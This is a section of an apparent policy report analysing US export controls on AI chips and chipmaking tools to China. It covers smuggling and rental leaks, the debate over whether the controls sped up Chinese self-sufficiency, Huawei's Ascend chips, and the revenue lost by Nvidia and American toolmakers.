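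### What the leaks do to the argument

Imports, smuggling and rentals gave Chinese developers about 2.15 million H100e of foreign-designed compute by the end of 2025. This total again uses Epoch AI's figure for smuggling. More than two-thirds of it came through channels that American rules left open. The H800, the H20 and the rental gap all resulted from how officials wrote the rules, and they mattered more than smuggling, which gets most of the attention.

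This weakens a common argument against the controls, that Chinese laboratories have built strong models despite them. Those laboratories had H800s, H20s, smuggled Blackwells and rented clusters, and even their Huawei chips contained Korean memory and often Taiwanese silicon. Their record is weak evidence of what they could do under controls that blocked access to all of this. It also doesn't prove that strict controls would work, because nobody has seen them in operation.

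Critics can argue that the controls should be judged on their leaky record because no government will ever manage controls that don't leak. That is fair for smuggling, since the trade figures for 2026 rose even after prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations. It is less convincing for licensed sales, which Washington can refuse, and for large rentals, which depend on big buildings, bank loans and a small number of operators. If BIS enforces the November rule, 2027 will be the first year in which the controls cover most of the routes at once.

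Leaks also make it less urgent for China to replace foreign chips. A developer that can get Nvidia hardware by any route keeps writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so Huawei and its Chinese rivals lose a demanding customer who would have found faults in their software. Wang estimates that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, although Epoch AI thinks Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as a source of new compute, measured by the chips' rated operations per second.

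The effect on Chinese factories is less clear. Foreign chips probably took few sales from Huawei in 2026, because it was short of memory and could not have filled many more orders. The leaks mainly relieved pressure on developers, who could put off moving to Chinese chips. Kok and colleagues report that firms which had treated Chinese chips as a back-up now treat them as a priority, but few are available for now. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

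## Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

Chinese chipmakers now have more orders than they can fill, and critics of the controls think Washington created much of that demand. The Cipher Brief grants that the controls bought time but argues that they also produced a separate Chinese ecosystem, independent of the West. The argument has four steps:

1. The controls take Nvidia out of the Chinese market.
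2. Chinese buyers turn to Huawei and other local designers.
3. The sales bring in money and bug reports, which make the local chips better.
4. The improved industry outlasts the controls.

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Nvidia could leave the Chinese market, and developers there could simply have fewer chips. Huawei could earn a lot of money and still lack the machines to make a better processor.

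### Nvidia's exit

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Blablová and Rahman put the share at 90%. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share had fallen to about 40% by 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and has forecast shares of about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026.

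Nvidia's market share can fall even if Chinese firms don't make more chips. Suppose Chinese firms sell 100,000 chips in a market of 2 million, which gives them 5%. If foreign sales then drop from 1.9 million to 100,000, the Chinese share rises to 50% with no extra output.

Huawei's output grew from a reported 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 to an expected 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At around $16,000 each, the 2024 chips were worth $3.2 billion. At $10,000 to $20,000 each, the 2026 chips would bring in $15 billion to $30 billion. That price range is a guess, because half the chips are 950PRs with cheaper memory, but Huawei's AI chip income has clearly multiplied. Smaller designers are growing too. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, and at least nine Chinese firms have passed 10,000 in shipments or orders.

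It is harder to say how much of this Huawei owes to Nvidia's absence. In 2024 Chinese firms could still buy weakened Nvidia chips, and they received about a million, five times Huawei's output. They evidently preferred even these to Huawei's, so the critics are probably right that many buyers switched only because they had to. By 2026, however, Huawei gained little from each additional customer because of the memory shortage. Extra demand lets it charge more and gives it a reason to expand, so most of the benefit comes later, if it can get the chipmaking machines.

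Huawei was also a serious competitor before most of the controls existed. Allen told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in mid-2019, a year before Nvidia sold an AI chip made on a comparable process. TSMC made the Ascend 910 at 7 nanometres. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, it ran at 256 trillion operations per second, about twice the speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time. Beijing had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to drop foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply the replacements. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. In 2022 the BR100, from the Chinese chip designer Biren, was briefly the fastest data-center chip in the world on paper, but similar restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept it off the market.

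Without the controls, Nvidia might still have lost much of its Chinese business, and to better Chinese-designed chips than those now on sale. But TSMC would have made those chips in Taiwan. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC weakened China's chip designers and gave SMIC one of its most important customers. This supports the critics' view that the controls sped up self-sufficiency if that means manufacturing, but undercuts it if it means having good Chinese-designed chips.

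### Older plans and newer urgency

The Chinese government set out to replace foreign chips and tools long before 2022. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In 2015 the government set targets with deadlines.

| Target | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made immersion DUV machines | before 2025 | limited commercial production in 2026 |
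| Chinese-made EUV machines | before 2030 | a prototype that had made no chips by August 2026 |
| 70% of chips from domestic suppliers | end of 2025 | about 30% |

The controls have not pushed China ahead of the schedule it had before them, at least on these three measures. Missing a target doesn't prove that the controls slowed China down, since governments often set targets they don't expect to meet in full.

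Chinese state funding for chips also predates the 2022 export controls. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, dates from 2014, although it added a third phase of 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) in 2024, according to Fintool. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts total public funding at $150 billion.

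Shivakumar and colleagues still think the controls made a large difference, because they changed what customers wanted. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and tools, but the companies mostly bought the better foreign ones. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) describes how this held back Chinese toolmakers. A chip factory that installs a worse machine loses yield and money, so it buys a foreign one. The local toolmaker then never sees its machines run in a busy factory, so it can't learn what goes wrong with them and stays behind. Subsidies did little to break this cycle because toolmakers directly received only 2.7% of the fund's money, a figure reported by The China Project. A factory that expects to lose its foreign suppliers may accept a worse local machine if the alternative is a foreign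 one that nobody will repair.

Beijing has added direct orders. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown quickly since the controls began. Shivakumar and colleagues put it at 10 to 15% before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Caixin Global (2025) gives only 21% for the second quarter of 2025, so the two sources must measure it differently, but both figures are well above the earlier level. Most of the gains were probably in machines for making older kinds of chip.

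Fear of controls seems to have mattered as much as the controls themselves. In April 2018 Washington restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders took it as a warning. The next year the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, with more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time, although no significant American control applied to YMTC then. A fair comparison of worlds with and without controls would therefore have to start in 2018 or earlier, rather than October 2022.

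Chinese toolmakers' research spending didn't jump the way their market share did. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. Perhaps the 2022 rules cut these firms off from American parts and advice just as Chinese customers became keener to buy from them. Or Chinese chip factories may have been spending their money on stockpiling foreign machines, since the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The research figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish theirs.

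Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American controls on those machines, and that its electric-car suppliers grew with Tesla's help. He thinks the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the controls on it do. He also thinks the controls strengthened China's desire to replace foreign tools, but that a stronger desire doesn't guarantee faster progress. His examples show that Chinese industries can succeed without being cut off, but not whether a cutoff helps in an industry like chipmaking tools, whose customers had long avoided Chinese products. The market-share figures suggest that it did help Chinese toolmakers, mainly in etching and deposition, where their machines were already close to good enough.

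### What studies of Chinese firms found

Economists have tried to measure the effect of American controls by comparing the Chinese companies they hit with similar companies they missed.

The cleanest comparison comes from an older rule. In 2006 BIS proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods with possible military uses. After public comments it dropped 18, and in June 2007 it restricted the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 with firms that had imported only goods from the 18. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90%, and imports from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers did not make up for the lost US supply. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, compared with the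 other firms. In response, their Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patent applications in those technologies.

BIS chose the 18 goods by considering their military value first, then American exports and whether China could buy them elsewhere. China's 2006 technology plan was starting at about the same time, and if it also favoured goods with more military value, some of the extra research would have happened without the rule. The study compares the two groups' trends before 2007, which helps, but it can't rule out the effect of new state money that arrived in the same years as the rule.

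In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched each firm on the Entity List with an unlisted firm in the same sector that had a similar patent history. They found that firms filed 9.9% fewer patents after being listed, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners showed no significant decline, and in some estimates they filed more.

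Other studies of the Entity List report gains. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being put on the Entity List increased patent applications and research spending among companies on mainland Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. But *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that being put on the list cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, without a significant effect on solvency. The fall in revenue makes some of the other findings harder to interpret, because several studies that the 2026 paper reviews use research intensity, which is research spending divided by revenue. If a firm loses 58% of its revenue and keeps its research budget unchanged, its research intensity rises to 2.4 times its previous level.

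Tariffs also complicate any study that covers the years after 2018, because their effects could be mistaken for those of export controls. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that greater exposure to American tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared whole fields of technology and found no significant drop in local Chinese filings. The only significant decline in patenting within China was in American filings, which fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields.

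The studies disagree partly because the controls they examined differ. The 2007 rule restricted particular goods and left the buyer free to work with Americans in other ways, while an Entity listing cuts a firm off from almost everything American, often including research partners. The two best-designed studies both found, however, that Chinese firms supplying the missing technology did more research. Liu and colleagues found a large increase among suppliers, and Cao and colleagues found a modest one in the fields that feed into the restricted ones.

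For AI chips, that would mean losses for Huawei and gains for SMIC, CXMT and the toolmakers behind them. But the 2022 rules also cut off those suppliers from American parts and expertise, so they can't respond as freely as the suppliers of 2007 could. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2022 controls. They also mostly measure patents and spending, which are weak evidence of whether a factory can make a million working processors.

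### CUDA, CANN and training on Ascend

If sales to Chinese developers are improving Huawei's products, the effect should appear first in the software, because engineers can fix a software bug in days but need years to design a new chip.

Developers who use Ascend chips write for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei introduced it in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. They complain of bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the language-technology company iFlytek to move their training code from CUDA to CANN and keep it running. This support is expensive, but it gives Huawei the kind of feedback that the backfire argument predicts.

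Weak software matters more for training a model than for running it. A finished model changes little, so engineers can adapt it to a new chip once and then serve millions of users. If one server crashes, the others can take over its requests. In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks, and one failure can stop all of them until engineers restart from a saved copy. Researchers also keep changing the code, and each change may need a function that CANN handles badly.

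ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for running models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, developers trained more than 90% on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5 in January 2024, and a reasoning model from the same company followed a year later. Huawei has also trained models on its own Ascend chips, but its published runs used only several thousand chips, while frontier runs at the time used hundreds of thousands.

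Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but still relied on Nvidia's to train them. The company now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the size of Huawei's own Horinger campus. DeepSeek intends to run models on the chips and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed and marketed the 950DT for both.

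DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips is good evidence that Chinese buyers have turned to local chips, and some evidence that those buyers are helping Huawei improve its products. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that the two companies will jointly define the design of a large Ascend system and tune it for long texts. Few customers could teach Huawei more about running large models. The work should also help with training by improving CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips, for example by speeding up basic operations. But it won't test whether tens of thousands of Ascends can run in sync for weeks, as large training runs require.

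### When Washington offered the H200

In 2026, Washington eased its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, which came close to testing whether Chinese chipmakers needed those controls to protect them from Nvidia. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 chips. But Beijing, which had discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 the year before, withheld approval for the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

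Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason when she announced in November that shipments had stopped. If those sales included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the chips would have cost $4,000 each, far below any plausible price, so either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or the count is too high.

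Kress's announcement is poor evidence about Beijing's intentions. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that new American export rules had come out the day before and Huang had left Nvidia the previous week. Beijing's import restrictions are better evidence, because Reuters had reported them before either event.

Those restrictions show that China's effort to replace Nvidia no longer depends on American controls, because the Chinese government restricted purchases that its own companies wanted to make. The fourth step of the backfire argument is therefore at least partly right, since protection for Huawei has outlasted one of the controls. But the industry's survival under import limits does not show that it could compete without them.

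It is unclear from this episode why Beijing acted. It may have planned all along to push Nvidia out once Huawei had a usable substitute, as its order to government agencies and state-owned companies before 2020 suggests. Or it may have learned from ZTE, Huawei's loss of TSMC and the reversals over the H20 that Washington could cut off any American chip at any time. Shivakumar and colleagues quote the view that "escaping this chokehold is more important in the long run" than any temporary advance. Unlike the earlier order, the H200 restrictions also cover private companies such as Alibaba. This suggests that distrust was a cause, but it could also reflect Huawei's progress, since its product was much better by 2026 than after it lost TSMC.

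Both explanations could be partly true, and they lead to different verdicts on the early controls. The controls did little harm if Beijing would have excluded Nvidia anyway, but if they led Beijing to distrust American suppliers, they caused some of the self-sufficiency drive that critics warned of. The difference matters less for a decision made today, because lifting the controls would not restore Nvidia's old position in either case. Huang told an interviewer in April that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, but Beijing now has a large say in whether Nvidia gets the market back.

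Allen similarly argues that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep paying for its own submarine programme. The analogy works better for chipmaking tools than for chips. Engineers in Shenzhen built their EUV prototype by taking apart ASML's machines, but SMIC can learn very little about how to manufacture an H200 from owning one. Selling chips also keeps Chinese developers on CUDA, and submarine sales would have no equivalent effect.

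### Chip controls raise demand, tool controls limit supply

Restricting Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers more customers, but restricting chipmaking tools and memory stops those designers from serving them. The debate often treats these restrictions as one policy.

Each year, Huawei can sell only as many chips as its customers want or its suppliers can make, whichever is fewer. To use invented numbers, suppose customers want 1 million Ascend chips a year when they can buy Nvidia's chips freely and 3 million when they can't.

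| Ascends that suppliers can make | Sales with Nvidia in the market | Sales with Nvidia banned | Gain to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 0.8 million | none |
| 1.5 million | 1 million | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 4 million | 1 million | 3 million | 2 million |

The ban on Nvidia leaves Huawei's sales unchanged in the first row and triples them in the last, so the strength of the backfire effect depends on how well the controls on tools and memory work. Over several years, unmet demand also affects supply by attracting investment. That money can pay for engineers, packaging lines and more CXMT factories, but it can't buy an EUV machine.

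| | Tools and memory restricted | Tools and memory freely sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia's chips restricted** | Strong demand for Chinese chips, slow growth in supply, and little compute for Chinese developers | Strong demand and the means to meet it, so the Chinese industry grows fastest |
| **Nvidia's chips freely sold** | Weak demand and limited supply, so the Chinese industry grows slowest, but developers get much more compute | Good Chinese chips that compete with Nvidia's and depend on foreign machines and memory |

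Critics should fear strict chip controls most when they are combined with weak controls on tools and memory. The United States came fairly close to that combination in 2023 and 2024. It banned the H800 in October 2023, but it left Samsung free to sell HBM to China for another fourteen months, and Chinese factories kept buying billions of dollars' worth of foreign tools. The H20 softened the effect by giving Chinese developers an American chip to buy.

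Selling chips while restricting chipmaking tools would do the most to hold back Huawei and SMIC, but it would also immediately give Chinese developers more compute, which the chip controls were meant to prevent. Combining H200 sales with the MATCH Act would follow this approach. But Beijing can refuse the chips, as it has done so far, and the result would then be much the same as if Washington had banned them.

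Controls on chipmaking tools can also speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, because they give Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American machines. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls "turbocharged" the effort to remove American tools from Chinese factories. But American firms lost some of this business to companies in third countries, which does not make China self-sufficient. The controls hold Chinese toolmakers back too, because the 2022 rules restrict the foreign parts they need. Chinese firms have met much of the demand for etching and deposition machines, but not for lithography machines. DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production* found no evidence that any Chinese factory could make 7 nm chips efficiently and at scale without American equipment.

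Experts told the news agency AFP that the November 2026 chip restrictions reduce Chinese developers' access to chips for now but strengthen the incentive to build domestic ones (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026). Developers who lose rented Nvidia chips will join a queue for Huawei's Ascend chips that is already more than a year long. How soon Huawei can supply them depends mostly on how fast CXMT learns to make HBM and whether CXMT can buy enough of the machines it needs before Congress restricts them.

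## What lost Chinese sales cost American chip firms

The controls could also shrink the US lead by weakening American chip firms. Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether the firm sells one million or five million, so a firm that loses a large market has to recover that cost from fewer customers. Its profits fall, it spends less on research, and its next products improve more slowly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument in *Export controls shrink global markets US semiconductors need to survive* (2023). It called access to the world market "existential" for industries with such large fixed costs and expected Chinese firms to gain the scale that American firms lost.

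There is good evidence that controls have cost American firms sales and profits, but much less that they have reduced research.

### ITIF's model of a full break

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates how much research spending American chip firms would lose if they stopped selling every kind of chip to China, including sensors for cars and memory for phones. That is far broader than any actual rule. China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American firms supplied $77 billion of that, which was 24% of their worldwide sales. These firms spent 17.7% of their revenue on research. ITIF assumes they would keep to that percentage, so their research spending would also fall by 24%, from $56 billion to $43 billion. ITIF uses the same method for milder cases.

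| Share of China sales lost | Revenue lost in first year | Research lost in first year | Research lost in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $16.6 billion |

ITIF's model leaves out the effect of lost research on later sales, which matters most here. ITIF calculates the loss in year 10 by increasing the first year's loss at the recent growth rate of American sales to China, which is under 2% a year. The world market grows at more than 5% a year in the model, so the American share of it recovers slightly, from 37.8% in year 5 to 39.5% in year 10. Without the lost Chinese sales, it would have been about 48%. If less research leads to worse products, the share should keep falling instead of recovering.

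Chinese firms also gain little. ITIF divides the lost sales among other countries by their current share of the world market for each kind of chip. South Korean firms get $20.6 billion and mainland Chinese firms get $9.1 billion, or 12% of the lost sales. After five years, Chinese firms have 7.5% of the world market instead of 6.3%. This split assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign firms from taking the orders. Washington does use the rule for AI chips, so more of those sales would go to Chinese firms or not happen at all.

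### What happened to suppliers of blacklisted firms

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured losses that had already happened. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its Entity List and two related lists, and matched them with a database of companies' suppliers and customers. They compared American suppliers of newly listed firms with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but had no listed customer. Each comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

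Within 20 trading days of the announcement, the affected suppliers' share prices were 2.5% below what general market movements predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with the other firms. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level, and banks lent them less and charged them more.

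Affected suppliers also ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese firms that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. The suppliers may have feared that these firms would resell goods to a listed company or be listed themselves. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which they take as a sign that the controls left firms' long-term investment opportunities largely intact. They did not test research spending. Firms that keep investing through a bad year probably try to protect research as well, but research budgets are largely salaries, and these firms were cutting jobs. The study's company accounts end in 2022, so it mostly captures earlier listings, such as Huawei's in 2019. The AI boom had not yet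 begun, so it could not replace the customers that suppliers lost.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm. A boom could hide some harm, since research can grow and still grow more slowly than it would have without the controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, however, warns that lost market share could undermine American competitiveness over time.

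### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia has the most AI chip sales to lose. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar 2025. Figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 12.3 | 20% | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 25.0 | 19% | 12.9 |
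| 2026 | 215.9 | 19.7 | 9% | 18.5 |

The China figures for 2024 to 2026 come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of a table in Nvidia's annual report, and are based on where customers are headquartered. The 2023 figure is based on billing address, so it is not quite comparable. All the figures include gaming chips and other products that the controls mostly do not restrict.

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, while the October 2023 rule was in force, because Nvidia was selling the H20. It fell in fiscal 2026, after Washington required a licence for that chip. How much Nvidia lost depends on what it would otherwise have sold. The minimum is the actual drop in revenue, $5.4 billion. But sales to the rest of the world grew by 86% that year, and if sales to China had grown as fast, they would have reached $46.6 billion, $27 billion more than they did. An opinion piece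 critical of the controls, carried by Fox News, gives a higher figure of $50 billion a year in lost sales for American chipmakers, and the last row below assigns all of that to Nvidia.

| Estimate of lost revenue | Compared with research budget ($18.5 billion) | Compared with Nvidia's growth that year ($85.4 billion) | Research it would have paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | 29% | 6% | $0.5 billion |
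| $27 billion | 146% | 32% | $2.3 billion |
| $50 billion | 270% | 59% | $4.3 billion |

The last column applies ITIF's method, using the 8.6% of revenue that Nvidia spent on research that year. In the middle case, Nvidia's research budget would have been about an eighth larger. That estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia's research spending grows more slowly than its sales. Research spending fell from 27% of revenue in fiscal 2023 to under 9% in 2026, and only six or seven cents of each extra dollar of revenue in 2026 went to research. At that rate, the missing $27 billion in revenue would have added less than $2 billion to the research budget.

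Nvidia's research spending rose by 43% in the year that its Chinese sales fell, and has grown faster since. Nvidia (2026) reported research spending of $13.4 billion for the six months to July 2026, up from $8.3 billion a year earlier. It spent $39 billion buying back its own shares in the same six months, about three times its research spending. Nvidia therefore has enough money for research, and is more likely to be limited by how many good engineers it can hire.

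Nvidia also lost money directly on the H20. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, records a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that the company no longer expected to use. That is nearly a quarter of a year's research budget. Sales under the licences granted in August 2025 brought in only about $60 million. For the H200, Nvidia wrote in February 2026 that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China". Beijing has been discouraging or blocking purchases, so American rules explain only part of the missing revenue, and probably a smaller part than in mid-2025.

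### Selling the chip to someone else

Supporters of the controls have a simple reply to these estimates of lost revenue. While there is a shortage of AI chips, any chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China it can sell to someone else. What it loses is then only the difference

loss = profit on the Chinese sale − profit on the best other use of the same memory, silicon and packaging

and this can be close to zero or even negative. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese buyers paid about $12,000 for one. A B300 has 288 gigabytes and costs around $40,000, by Epoch AI's assumption. So the memory for three H20s, worth $36,000 in sales to China, would be enough for one B300 worth $40,000. The B300 also takes two large dies where three H20s take three. The comparison is rough, because the B300 needs a newer generation of memory, but it doesn't leave much room for a loss. For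 the H200, Washington's 25% cut makes a Chinese sale less attractive still.

Supply was tight in 2026. In August, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year while warning of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). Nvidia told investors that its commitments to suppliers had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, mainly for memory and manufacturing. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. In the same filing, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, with no sales of data-center processors to China.

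The argument doesn't cover chips that Nvidia has already made for China. The H20 computes too slowly to appeal to most buyers who can choose a better chip. Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but that was small compared with the write-down. The write-down was a one-time cost of changing the rules without notice, and firms can avoid another by no longer designing chips for the Chinese market.

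Lost Chinese sales would hurt Nvidia more if demand fell elsewhere. With no other buyer for the chips, Nvidia would lose almost the full profit on each order. At its usual gross margin of 75%, $27 billion of lost sales would mean about $20 billion of lost profit, more than its whole research budget for fiscal 2026. It would also still owe money to its suppliers, although it can cancel or adjust some of those contracts. Nvidia's sales depend heavily on a few customers. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said they expected the five largest cloud companies to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. If those companies cut back instead, China would become valuable to Nvidia again.

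The reply also gets weaker over longer periods, even without a slump. Memory and packaging are scarce this year because factories take years to build. If Nvidia could have counted on Chinese orders, it might have signed larger supply contracts in 2023 or 2024, and there would be more capacity today. So the shortage results partly from how much demand suppliers expected, and the controls lowered that expectation somewhat.

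### Toolmakers depend more on China

American toolmakers are more exposed to the loss of Chinese sales than Nvidia. According to their annual reports, China provided 37% of Applied Materials' sales in fiscal 2024, 42% of Lam Research's and 43% of KLA's, up from 26 or 27% at each the year before. In fiscal 2025 China's share was still between 30 and 34% at all three, and nearly a third at the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

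These shares rose after the 2022 controls because Chinese factories hurried to buy the machines they could still get. So far, the rules have mostly brought toolmakers' Chinese sales forward and shifted them toward less advanced machines. Toolmakers could lose revenue later, when the stockpiling ends or if Congress passes something like the MATCH Act. A toolmaker with a third of its sales in China would lose 17% of its revenue if those sales halved, and it could not count on growing by 65% in the same year, as Nvidia did.

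Toolmakers could sell some of those machines elsewhere. Memory makers and foundries outside China need the same kinds of tools and are expanding, partly because of Nvidia's orders. But much of what toolmakers sell in China is for making older kinds of chips, and no other country is building factories for those at a similar rate.

Other lost orders go to toolmakers in third countries. A November 2024 report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) warns that this takes research money away from the American industry. Crosignani and colleagues similarly found that, across industries, when BIS listed a Chinese firm, its existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries.

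Sales lost to Dutch or Japanese toolmakers hurt American companies but have little effect on the US lead in AI, because American foundries and TSMC can buy from those toolmakers too. The losses matter more if the allied firms sell China machines that American firms are barred from selling, since the controls are then less effective and American firms still lose just as much revenue.

### Huawei's sales abroad

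Critics also worry that countries other than China will adopt Huawei's Ascend chips. A government or telecoms company that buys them also gets Huawei's networking equipment and CANN software. Its engineers learn to use these, and moving back to Nvidia later would mean rewriting code. If enough countries bought Ascend chips, Huawei would have the revenue and community of developers that Nvidia has now, and American rules would have less influence over who gets computing power.

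There is little sign that Huawei is exporting AI chips in large numbers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering its older 910B to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. No deal was final, and the quantities were in the low thousands, compared with the roughly 5.9 million chips Nvidia is shipping this year.

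BIS's warning against using Ascend chips may deter some buyers, but supply limits Huawei's exports more, because the company can't fill its orders at home. Exporting a tenth of its 2026 output would provide the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, or 0.4% of what Nvidia produces. Beijing might accept those exports for diplomatic reasons, but they would worsen China's own compute shortage in the short run. Huawei's exports would become a more serious concern if Chinese memory production grew enough to leave the company with chips to spare, which is unlikely before about 2030 according to Epoch AI's forecasts.

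Chinese software could spread sooner than Chinese chips. Nvidia warns investors that open-source models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' chips. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, so a foreign company that adopts one might later consider the hardware that the model's developers tuned it for. For now, these models also help sell American hardware, and Nvidia has been adapting its products to run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models well.

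### Buyers who avoid American parts

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that firms in third countries may also turn away from American suppliers, preferring those less likely to burden them with future restrictions. As possible evidence, it cites the New York Fed finding that affected American firms gained no new customers in allied countries. This is weak support, because allied buyers may not have needed more of these products, and Crosignani and colleagues themselves attribute the result to how slowly supply chains adjust.

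Nvidia's recent orders don't show much reluctance among foreign buyers either. In August it announced projects with the Japanese government and with large South Korean companies, and 35 new supercomputers in Europe. These buyers need Nvidia's chips and have few alternatives, though, so their orders are weak evidence that they trust American supply.

Makers of chipmaking tools have more choice over whether to use American parts, such as the Cymer lasers that ASML gets from California. American law has ordinarily covered a foreign-made product sold to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, with stricter limits for some chipmaking machines. A foreign toolmaker could therefore escape that rule by replacing some of its American parts. If the MATCH Act lowered the limit to zero for the machines it covers, the firm would have to replace all of them. That is much harder,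 but a firm that managed it could sell to China when its competitors could not.

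## How much model capability the compute gap buys

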